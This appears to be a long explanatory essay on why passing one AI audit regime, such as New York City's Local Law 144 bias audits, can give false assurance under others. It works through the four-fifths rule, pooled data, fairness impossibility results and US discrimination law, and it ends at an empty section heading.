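# When passing one regime's AI audit gives false assurance under another

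## What an AI audit claims and which rules it answers to

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria so that other people can rely on the result. Legislators, standards bodies and AI companies have all written such criteria for different purposes, and a system that falls under several sets can meet one and fail another. When a customer, a regulator or a member of the public treats a pass under one set as proof of compliance with another, the audit has given false assurance, even if the auditor made no mistake.

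HiredScore's software grades job applicants from A to D by how closely they match a job's stated requirements. In February 2024 the company commissioned an outside audit to the specification in New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, although it maintained that the law did not cover its tools. The auditor used a year of data from ten large customers to compare grades by gender and by ethnicity, and the published outcome was "no evidence of disparate impact". (Disparate impact is the US legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient job-related justification.) Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, bought HiredScore the same year. According to HR Dive, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2025 that applicants screened by HiredScore's features could join a suit against Workday over alleged discrimination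 against people aged 40 and over. That claim is undecided, and Workday was still contesting it in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The audit and the lawsuit do not contradict each other. The auditor compared men with women and ethnic groups with one another, as Local Law 144 requires, but the law does not require comparing applicants under 40 with those over 40. A tool could penalize long careers equally across sexes and ethnic groups, score well on every ratio in such an audit, and still shut out older people. The audit did not test whether HiredScore's software does this.

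### Audit, regime and false assurance

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its writers' work as New York bias auditors, defines an audit as an independent outside evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. The auditor must be able to verify or observe each criterion and reach an unambiguous opinion on it from the evidence available, and the system must satisfy all the criteria. An audit therefore ends in a determination, such as pass or fail, whereas an impact assessment ends in an open list of risks.

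Independence is the part of this definition most often missing in practice. Many suppliers assess their own products under EU law, and AI developers run many of their own safety tests. These assessments are still audits in the broad sense, because they apply stated criteria and produce results that outsiders are meant to rely on. Whoever performs it, an audit supports only the claim that a specific system met specific criteria on a specific date, based on the evidence examined.

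A regime is a law, standard or company policy together with the bodies that apply it and the consequences it attaches to a result. The bodies matter as much as the text, because an audit report from a regime with little policing deserves less weight than the same report from a regime with regular inspections. For example, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The State Comptroller examined the department's work and called that enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

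False assurance is confidence in compliance or safety that an audit result does not support, even when the result is correct on its own terms. Rechecking the auditor's calculations will often not reveal it, because the error can lie in what the reader concludes from the result.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids an employer or employment agency to use an automated employment decision tool on candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Its rules count software as such a tool only if the output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or is used to overrule conclusions that people reached by other means.

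For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two quantities:

selection rate = members of a group selected ÷ members of the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

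That figure is exactly the threshold of the US four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. If 39 women were selected, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection and is not the legal test of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

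Many tools produce a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. The audit uses the median as its cutoff, but an employer may use a different one.

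The auditor must report these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and must state how many applicants were excluded because their category was unknown. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the group's numbers and a reason. In the city's own worked example of a résumé screener, only Native American women fall below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.789 and 7 of 17 selected. One more selection would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. Since 17 people are well under 2% of the 2,571 in the example, an auditor could omit the only ratio that breaches the four-fifths rule.

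New York City's Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold. The city states in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. In one of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" places 25% of Asian women above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. When a vendor reports that its tool passed, the threshold must therefore come from somewhere else. HiredScore names the four-fifths rule as the threshold in its audit, which is a federal benchmark and not part of the city's law.

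### A bad audit, a weak standard and a misread result

Public criticism of AI audits tends to run together three problems that call for different remedies.

Some audits are simply bad. In some of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the results show nothing about how the tool treats real people. The remedy is better auditors and someone to check their work. However, an audit of invented applicants may well comply with the city's rules, which set no requirements for test data.

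A competent auditor can also comply fully with a weak standard. Local Law 144 has defects that only legislators can fix. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues, citing earlier research on the rule-making, link this gap to industry lobbying. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company may post a sound audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), based on interviews with auditors and other experts, criticizes the law for requiring companies to publish results without requiring them to stop using biased tools.

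The remaining problem arises when the audit is competent and the standard is reasonable for its purpose, but somebody takes the result as evidence for something the audit didn't test. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, a vendor document on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, describes a Local Law 144 audit as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". A comparison of selection rates by sex and race could not establish that, however well the auditor made it. Either the wording of the claim or the rule by which others accept it needs to change.

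Stronger standards could reduce the misreading of audits but would not end it. If New York had required audits to cover age and disability, the 2024 audit in the HiredScore case would at least have included an age comparison for the parties to argue about. But no standard covers every harm, population and date. Even if New York's law were much tougher, a British employment tribunal could not tell from an audit done under it whether a particular employer had a good enough reason for using a test.

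### Seven points on which two regimes can differ

Whether a result under one regime supports a conclusion under another depends on seven things.

1. What is examined. The object may be a model, a product built on the model, one customer's deployment of that product, or a whole organisation. A management-system certificate, such as one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, attests that an organisation follows certain processes. A New York bias auditor looks at the outputs of a single tool.

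2. Which harm. Local Law 144 concerns unequal selection by sex, race and ethnicity. US federal age-discrimination law protects people aged 40 and over. A developer of highly capable models may be looking for help with biological weapons and nothing else.

3. Which measure and threshold. Two regimes can agree about the harm and still measure it differently. Under New York State discrimination law, as Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes it, an employer may be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory effect unless it shows that the tool is job-related, that business necessity supports its use, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. An impact ratio is silent on all of that.

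4. Whose data. The 2024 audit of HiredScore used a sample from ten global customers. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports a later analysis of one of the same tools, using only Workday's own applicants in the New York area for five high-volume job profiles. Both ended with a finding of no evidence of disparate impact. Workday adds that its result is specific to its own use and that outcomes may differ with other jobs, applicants and settings, which is a good deal more careful than most vendors' summaries.

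5. At what date. An employer may rely on a Local Law 144 audit for one year. Other regimes call for an assessment before a product goes on sale, or again after a substantial change to it. A vendor can update a model many times within any of these periods.

6. Who is responsible. New York places the duty on the employer or agency that uses the tool, even where the vendor commissioned the audit. The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name.

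7. What follows from failure. The consequence can be a fine, a bar on selling the product, damages to the people harmed, or a delay that a company imposes on itself. In New York a poor ratio costs nothing under Local Law 144, while use of an unaudited tool brings a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use a separate violation.

The object, harm, measure, data and date determine what an audit result is evidence of. A mismatch on any one of them can be enough to prevent a pass under one regime from being valid under another. Responsibility and consequences have a less direct effect: they determine who needed the result and how much depended on it, and therefore how hard anyone had reason to look for faults.

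### Legal compliance and safety

A reader can draw two kinds of unsupported conclusion from a passed audit. One is legal, as when an employer assumes that a New York bias audit protects it against discrimination claims in general. Local Law 144 rules this out by preserving every candidate's right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission. Lawyers can usually find such an error by comparing the two sets of rules, and a court can settle it.

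The other conclusion is about what the system will do to people. Only further evidence of the system's behaviour can support it, so comparing legal texts does not help. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a system that appears not to discriminate in laboratory tests may still discriminate once an organisation uses it in a specific setting.

Whether an employer complies with Local Law 144 doesn't establish whether its hiring tool is safe. The law requires ten business days' notice to candidates, so an employer who gives nine has broken it even if the tool is fair. The employer with the "culture fit" tool and its ratio of 0.33 has complied if the paperwork is in order.

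### Three fields where the problem arises

Hiring tools have the longest public audit record because Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results. These tools are also subject to federal, state and city discrimination law. If an employer recruits in Europe, they are subject to rules on indirect discrimination too, which is the EU and UK counterpart of disparate impact. Most false assurance about hiring tools concerns legal compliance, and courts are beginning to encounter it.

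The second field is product law. Before a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, is sold or used, the EU AI Act requires its provider to show that it meets requirements such as those on data, documentation and human oversight. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and for hiring tools the provider carries it out itself. The Act does not call it an audit, though *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites an argument by Mökander and colleagues for treating it as one. A company may also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which a customer can easily mistake for evidence of a conformity assessment.

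The developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have written much of their own regime. In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out how it tests its models for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and which safeguards the results trigger. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides what happens when a model crosses one of the thresholds, although legislators in California and the EU have begun to impose duties too. False assurance here is mainly about safety. A model may stay below every threshold and still be dangerous in a way the framework doesn't list, or under conditions the testers didn't try.

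## The arithmetic of a pass that does not carry over

It is easiest to see in hiring how one system can earn opposite verdicts, because anyone can work the tests by hand.

### A cutoff the audit did not use

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and a tool scores them all. Of the 1,000 people above the median, 520 are men and 480 are women. Under New York's Local Law 144, the scoring rates are 52% and 48%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92, well above four-fifths. But the employer has time for only 200 interviews and invites the highest scorers, 130 men and 70 women. The selection rates are now 13% and 7%, and the ratio is 0.54.

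Both figures are correct. They differ because the two regimes (here, the audit and the employer) use different thresholds, and two groups can look alike in the middle of a scale but differ at the top. Small differences between the groups are enough to cause this. If both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the numbers above fit a gap in averages of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, with the women's scores about 17% less spread out than the men's.

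Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticize New York's median test for missing differences in spread. In one of their theoretical cases, both groups average 50 points but differ in spread, and the median ratio stays at exactly 1 however large that difference becomes. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, for example, a cutoff of 65 points would admit about 14% of the widely spread group and 0.6% of the other. A cutoff of 43 would favor the other group, admitting the widely spread group at 0.79 times its rate.

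Filippi and colleagues also used real data from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used a score of 50 as its cutoff. Using records on 77,460 candidates, they compared the median test with a test at the company's cutoff for each model, once by gender and once by ethnicity. The two tests disagreed about at least one group in 4 of the 20 comparisons, and in 3 of those 4 the median test passed a group that failed at the real cutoff. Under one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities passed at the median with a ratio of 0.85 but failed at the cutoff with 0.75. Under another, Asian candidates just failed at the median with 0.799 but passed at the cutoff with 0.91.

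These figures come from one company, so they don't give a rate for the industry. They probably understate the problem for employers who interview only the top few percent, since few real cutoffs are likely to be closer to the median than one halfway up the scale. If the auditor knows the employer's cutoff, they can simply calculate the ratio there. A vendor with many customers may not know their cutoffs, in which case Filippi and colleagues suggest reporting the share of all possible cutoffs at which a group's ratio is at least 0.8. That share was 65% for the group whose ratio was 0.85 at the median.

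### Whose applicants are in the sample

Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. The vendor's other customers select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. If the auditor pools the data, the totals are 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, and the ratio is 0.96. The first employer can publish 0.96, although its own applicants are a tenth of the sample.

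The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lets an employer use pooled data on one condition, that it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. It requires no minimum contribution and no separate ratio for each employer. Other companies' results may be the best forecast available to a first-time user, but they are evidence about those companies' applicants.

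Pooling can also produce a low ratio when each employer selects men and women at equal rates. Suppose a law firm selects half of its applicants, 450 of 900 men and 50 of 100 women, while a shop selects a tenth, 10 of 100 men and 90 of 900 women. Each employer has a ratio of 1.00, but together they select 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.30. Because of this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, any one employer's ratio can be higher or lower than the pooled ratio.

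American courts have to settle the same question about whose data to use. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn. The comparison could be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and some claims have failed because the population chosen was too broad. A New York bias audit leaves that choice largely to whoever supplies the records.

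### Tools that pass separately and fail together

Many employers chain several tools. Suppose a résumé parser approves 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and a ranking tool, run on the same people, also approves 500 of each. Each tool has a ratio of 1.00. The employer interviews only the people both tools approve. The two tools' approvals overlap more for men than for women, so 400 men pass both but only 250 women do. The ratio for the whole process is 250 ÷ 400, or about 0.63.

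The audits here differ in what they test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules do not settle whether the auditor should test the tool alone, the whole decision process, or some part of it. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that bias often arises from how components interact, so every supplier may believe it complies while the assembled system discriminates. Their paper reviews literature and law and does not measure a working system. The arithmetic proves that the problem is possible, but its frequency is unknown.

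### Large samples and small ones

The four-fifths rule compares two selection rates without regard to the number of people in each group. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, although 500 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. The standard error of the gap, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce, is only about 0.7 percentage points. The five-point gap is about seven times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

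Another tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.60, a clear failure. But if the employer had picked eight of those 20 people at random, a gap at least that wide would have appeared about 65% of the time.

Researchers have known about both errors for decades. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written soon after federal officials issued the rule, found that the rule leads to large statistical errors in both directions in many situations. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated the rule in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* and found that it often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ. If each group has 50 applicants and a true selection rate of 50%, one group's observed selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time.

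The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows for this. A difference that passes the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and one that fails may not be if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The word "practical" matters because, in large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap between 50% and 49% is more than four standard errors, though few people would call it a serious disparity.

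New York requires the ratio but not a significance test. In the city's "culture fit" example, two groups set the benchmark of 75%. One of them consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. They are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor cannot leave them out under the 2% exemption. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their own results.

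The federal benchmark may disappear. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A vendor that advertised a four-fifths pass would then be citing a benchmark the commission no longer endorsed. Its customers could still face disparate-impact claims, because those claims rest on a statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

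### When the groups differ in qualifications

An auditor can repair all of the conflicts so far with another calculation or better data. Some conflicts between tests have no such repair. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are qualified for a job, and a flawless selector picks every qualified person and nobody else. It selects 60% of the women and 40% of the men, so the men's ratio is 0.67 and the selector fails the four-fifths rule. To select 50 from each group, it would have to turn away ten qualified women and admit ten unqualified men. Even reaching 0.8 takes at least eight errors, for example by admitting eight unqualified men. (Legal systems differ on whether an employer may adjust results by sex in this way.)

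Conversely, a tool could select 50 qualified women and 50 unqualified men and have a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that regulators can apply the ratio to tools in live use because it does not require knowing who was qualified. For the same reason, a ratio of 1.00 cannot confirm that a tool judges qualifications accurately. The two tests address different harms, the exclusion of a group and the misjudging of individuals.

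Somebody also had to measure who was "qualified." If an employer's records of good performance reflect the prejudices of past managers, the figures of 60 and 40 will reflect them too, and a selector that looks flawless when checked against those records will reproduce the prejudice.

Real tools make mistakes. Suppose one selects 60 women, of whom 45 are qualified, and 40 men, of whom 30 are qualified. Its results depend on the test:

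| Test | Women | Men | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants selected | 60% | 40% | Fails four-fifths (0.67) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 75% | 75% | Equal |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 25% | 25% | Equal |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 37.5% | 16.7% | Unequal |

No amount of tuning would make the last three rows equal while the tool still selects some unqualified people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

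false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. For the women the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.375, and for the men it is 0.67 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.167. If PPV and the false negative rate are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless PPV is 1 and the tool never selects anyone unqualified.

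Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, which covered 6,150 people, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates so far apart, an imperfect tool that passed the company's test was bound to fail ProPublica's.

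*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give each person a probability. Such a tool can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that if the tool gives some women a score of 0.7, 70% of those women are qualified, and the same holds for men and for every other score. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too.

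The reason takes two lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. Calibration forces a group's overall average score to equal its base rate p, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and therefore x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p).

If x and y are the same for both groups, so is the left-hand side. But the right-hand side is 1.5 for the women and 0.67 for the men. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for human decision-makers as well as software.

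These theorems show that if one regime requires equal predictive value and another requires equal error rates, a fallible tool applied to groups with different base rates must violate at least one requirement, however much it is audited. They do not make every pair of regimes incompatible. They concern exact or nearly exact equality, so a tool may be able to satisfy both regimes if one tolerates some disparity, as the four-fifths rule does, and base rates are similar.

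### How far a pass should raise confidence

Most pairs of regimes do not logically conflict, so a system that passes audit A may or may not comply with standard B. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much more likely compliance with B is once we know the system passed A.

Suppose half of 1,000 systems comply with B, and audit A passes 95% of the compliant systems and 85% of the non-compliant ones. Then 475 compliant and 425 non-compliant systems pass. Of these 900 systems, about 53% comply with B, compared with 50% of the original 1,000.

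Bayes' theorem states the same thing in terms of odds:

odds of complying with B after a pass = odds before × (pass rate among systems that comply with B ÷ pass rate among systems that do not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. Vendors like to talk about the 95%, but a pass is weak evidence of compliance because A also passes 85% of the systems that break B. If A passed only 10% of those systems, a pass would raise the probability of compliance from 50% to 90%. These rates are hypothetical, and estimating real ones would require testing the same systems under both regimes.

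Even without such a study, the overall pass rate limits how likely a system that passes is to comply with B. That probability can't exceed the share of all systems that comply with B divided by the share that pass the audit. If half comply and 90% pass, it is at most 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, however well designed the audit is. An audit that nearly every system passes therefore gives a buyer little assurance about B unless nearly every system complies with B anyway.

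A failure can be far more informative than a pass. In the example, 25 of the 100 systems that fail audit A comply with B, so knowing that a system failed lowers the probability that it complies from 50% to 25%. A customer could therefore reasonably treat a failed New York audit as a warning that a tool may be illegal elsewhere, while giving little weight to a pass.

Companies often display several certificates at once. Ten passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise the probability from 50% to about 75% if the audits were independent given whether the system complies with B. They will rarely be independent, because auditors who read the same policies and test the same sample tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, the other nine certificates add nothing to the first.

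### When a pass does carry over

Passing an audit under regime A shows that a system complies with regime B when A requires everything B does, at least as strictly, for the same system, data and date. Any system that breaks B then also breaks A, so it can pass only if the auditor makes an error. If auditors wrongly pass 5% of the systems that break B, and pass 95% of those that comply with it, a pass raises the probability of compliance with B from 50% to 95%.

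Suppose a Local Law 144 audit finds that the selection rate for every combined group, such as Black women or white men, is at least 0.8 of the highest group's rate. The rate for women as a whole is an average of the rates for the groups of women, weighted by their size, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The same is true for men and for each ethnic group. A tool that passes the four-fifths test on the combined groups must therefore also pass it on sex and on race, as long as the auditor has left nobody out.

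Equal selection rates by sex and by race do not guarantee equal rates for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 50%, but the ratio for white women and for Black men is 0.67 (their 40% rate divided by the highest group's 60%).

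Containment is also easily lost, even when the audit's threshold is higher than the rule's. For example, an audit might require a ratio of 0.9 in data pooled across employers, while a rule requires 0.8 for each employer. An employer with a ratio of 0.96 in the pooled data but 0.60 among its own applicants would pass the audit and fail the rule.

A pass can carry over without containment if systems that break B nearly always fail A too. This happens when one fault causes both failures. A tool that marks down employment gaps will tend to hurt women who have raised children, and probably people who have been seriously ill, so a good ratio for women is some evidence that the tool does not penalize disability. A penalty on long careers that affects both sexes equally does not show up in that ratio. Evidence of such a correlation has to come from data on similar systems, and the correlation can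 weaken once vendors start designing for the test. For example, a vendor can adjust its scores until the ratio at the median passes 0.8, which improves its audit result but may leave the top 200 unchanged.

### The argument from diligence

A defender of audits could reply that companies that pass any serious audit tend to be careful, and that careful companies are more likely to comply with other rules too, even rules the auditor never checked. This argument is sound in form because it treats carefulness as a common cause of success under A and B. Its strength depends on how well the audit separates careful companies from careless ones.

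Suppose half of vendors are careful, and that 80% of careful vendors comply with B but only 20% of careless ones do. If 95% of careful vendors and 75% of careless ones pass audit A, a pass raises the probability that a vendor complies with B from 50% to about 54%. If A is stricter and only 20% of careless vendors pass, while careful vendors still pass 95% of the time, the probability rises to about 70%. If a pass is evidence of compliance with B only because it suggests that the vendor is careful, the probability cannot exceed 80%, the compliance rate among careful vendors.

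A company's decision to undergo an audit is separate evidence from the result. A covered employer in New York must have its tool audited, so having an audit reveals little about the employer's character beyond a willingness to obey that law. A voluntary audit may reveal more, but companies that expect a good result are more likely to volunteer, and those that get a bad one can choose not to disclose it.

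A vendor's diligence can therefore fairly put it ahead of another on a shortlist, but it is a poor reason to skip the test for a particular harm. A careful company can comply with every rule it knows about and still never have compared its older applicants with its younger ones.

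## Legal analysis: hiring tests built for American rules under other discrimination law

An impact ratio compares outcomes between groups. Courts in discrimination cases also examine why an employer used a test, whether something fairer would have worked as well, and sometimes how the employer arrived at a balanced result. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union require different answers to these questions, though vendors sell much the same hiring tools in all three. Even in the United States, where the four-fifths rule originated, a court would not accept a good ratio as proof that a tool is lawful.

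### The three steps of a Title VII claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court first applied it to unintended effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote this form of liability, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991.

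A claim that gets as far as trial now has three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets them out, in an opinion that otherwise attacks the way federal agencies have applied the theory:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
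3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio is relevant only to step one, and it may not be enough even for that. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon company pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and the other jobs mostly to white people. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the gap. Watkins and colleagues add that the parties must agree on a statistical test, and that reliable tests such as the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test sometimes give conflicting results on the same data.

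In the earlier example, the employer's tool selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while its vendor's pooled audit reported a ratio of 0.96. A rejected woman could sue using the employer's own figures. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in 100, so she would have good evidence for step one, and the pooled ratio would not rebut it. At step two, the employer would have the burden of showing that the tool's scores relate to the work, and a New York bias audit does not contain evidence of that. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that employers often receive only high-level summaries from their vendors. An employer with only a summary would lack the documents to meet this burden.

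Sharma and Molamohammadi also find it unclear whether the four-fifths rule applies at screening, at interview or at the final hiring decision. The Supreme Court partly answered this for Title VII liability in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test as the first step in promotion, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that this favorable final result was no defense against a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test. An employer with balanced hiring figures can therefore still be liable for a screening tool that disproportionately rejects one group.

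### What a good ratio excuses

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted together in 1978. Under the Guidelines, using a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discrimination unless the employer has validated it. Employers can validate a procedure by showing that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work (criterion-related validity), that the test's content is representative of the job, as a typing test is for a typist (content validity), or that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job (construct validity). The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34, 19 and 25 essential documentation items in the Guidelines for these three methods, respectively.

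This work is required only if the procedure has an adverse impact. A vendor that keeps its ratios above 0.8 may therefore never have to show that its tool identifies good workers. If a court later finds an adverse impact in one customer's data, perhaps through a significance test, that customer may have no validation study to offer.

A tool with a poor impact ratio, such as 0.6, can still be lawful under Title VII if it predicts job performance well and nobody can point to an equally effective tool with less disparate impact.

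### How a rule of thumb became a software metric

Programmers who check a model for bias often use a quantity called "disparate impact", which popular fairness toolkits calculate automatically. Watkins and colleagues trace it to a definition in the computer science literature:

disparate impact exists if (share of the minority with a good outcome ÷ share of the majority with a good outcome) ≤ 0.8

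They argue that the metric distorts the federal rule. It turns a guide for enforcement agencies with limited resources into a definition, and extends it from employment to any yes-or-no prediction. It also compares only two groups, with the majority in the denominator, whereas the rule compares every racial or ethnic group with whichever group has the highest selection rate.

The last change can reverse a result. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white applicants, who are the majority, 60% of Asian applicants and 36% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 0.90, a pass, if the benchmark is the majority, but 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60, a failure, if the benchmark is the group with the highest selection rate. Watkins and colleagues also note that the metric changes if the programmer counts rejections instead of selections. A tool that selects 2% of men and 1% of women has a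 ratio of 0.5 for selections, but its rejection rates of 98% and 99% are almost identical.

The term "disparate impact" causes a further problem because it also describes what a court finds at the end of a case. A programmer who reports "no disparate impact" may mean only that one fraction exceeded 0.8, but a customer's lawyer could read it as a legal conclusion. HiredScore's published result of "no evidence of disparate impact" could be misread the same way. Watkins and colleagues accept that computer scientists can help establish the statistical evidence, but they object to treating that evidence as the verdict.

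### When correcting the ratio breaks the law

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women reach that score. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.60. If the employer lowers the cutoff for women to 66 and ten more women qualify, the ratio rises to 0.80.

That correction is illegal under Title VII, which since 1991 has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each racial group. A vendor whose software adds points to one group's scores is doing much the same thing. A New York bias audit of the adjusted tool would show a better ratio, and the audit would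 not have to include how the vendor achieved it.

Discarding a test can also be illegal. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a claim. A large statistical gap was not enough, since the city might have defended the exam at step two or three. An employer that abandons a tool partway through a hiring round because of one bad ratio takes a similar risk.

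The Court allowed employers to consider, before anyone takes a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. On that basis, a vendor could search for features that hurt one group and remove them for everyone before the tool is used. But the Office of Legal Counsel, relying in part on a dissent by Justice Alito, treats even neutral-looking changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. If courts adopt that view, a vendor would face much less legal risk removing a feature that fails to predict job performance than one that predicts it well, because the failure to predict would be a reason unrelated to race.

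### American products in British hiring

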